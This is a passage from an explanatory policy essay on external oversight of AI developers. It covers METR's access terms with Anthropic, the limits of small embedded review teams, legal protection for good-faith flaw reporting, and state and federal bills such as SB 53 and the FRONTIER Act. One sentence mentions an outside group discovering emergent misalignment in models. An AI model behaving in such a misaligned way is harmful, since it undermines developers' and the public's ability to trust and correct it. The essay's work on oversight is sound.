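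METR's independence is harder to judge. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Depending on the companies' goodwill gives METR a reason to be lenient, though its record suggests that it has not been. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research, and criticised the company's use of a small staff survey. In November it questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed a warning threshold. The arrangement still depends on Anthropic continuing to give METR access, and the terms that CNA describes cover access and publication but do not include a right to stop a dangerous test.

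Six people also cannot look for problems in as many different ways as a large public can. They are likely to look where they expect trouble, and neither OpenAI nor any regulator had chosen the group that discovered emergent misalignment. If embedded reviewers miss one flaw in three, a second team with the same methods may miss mostly the same ones, while a team with different ideas could find many of them. A company could get some of this variety by admitting several groups with different expertise, as Anthropic says it intends to do.

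The October terms are better than those METR had for its November study because they limit redactions to narrow categories and let METR contest them. If Anthropic applies these terms to the next assessment, the public should be able to see more of the evidence. Congress could go further by subpoenaing Anthropic, as Piper has suggested, according to thezvi. A subpoena would get the full findings to people the company did not select.

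### Protecting researchers and requiring reports

Most independent researchers will never evaluate models from inside Anthropic. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) compare them with software security researchers, who have established ways to report flaws and whom many companies promise not to sue if they act in good faith. Someone who tests an AI model, by contrast, may break the company's terms of service and lose their account. Longpre and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith research, standard forms for reporting flaws, and a shared system that sends each report to every developer whose models may have the same flaw. These measures would let more people review closed models at little risk of misuse, but only models that outsiders can already use.

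Laws can extend oversight to a company's internal use of its models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state. The developers write these assessments themselves, and the public does not see the summaries. Illinois's SB 315 addresses self-assessment by requiring audits. How much an audit adds will depend on who picks the auditor, how much the auditor can see and whether anyone has to act on the findings.

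The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national version of California's approach and New York's similar law. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, its provisions include reports on internal use, incident reports and an emergency power to shut systems down. The bill would also permanently bar states from enforcing their own rules and give enforcement to a single official in the Commerce Department, so nobody else could act if that official chose not to.
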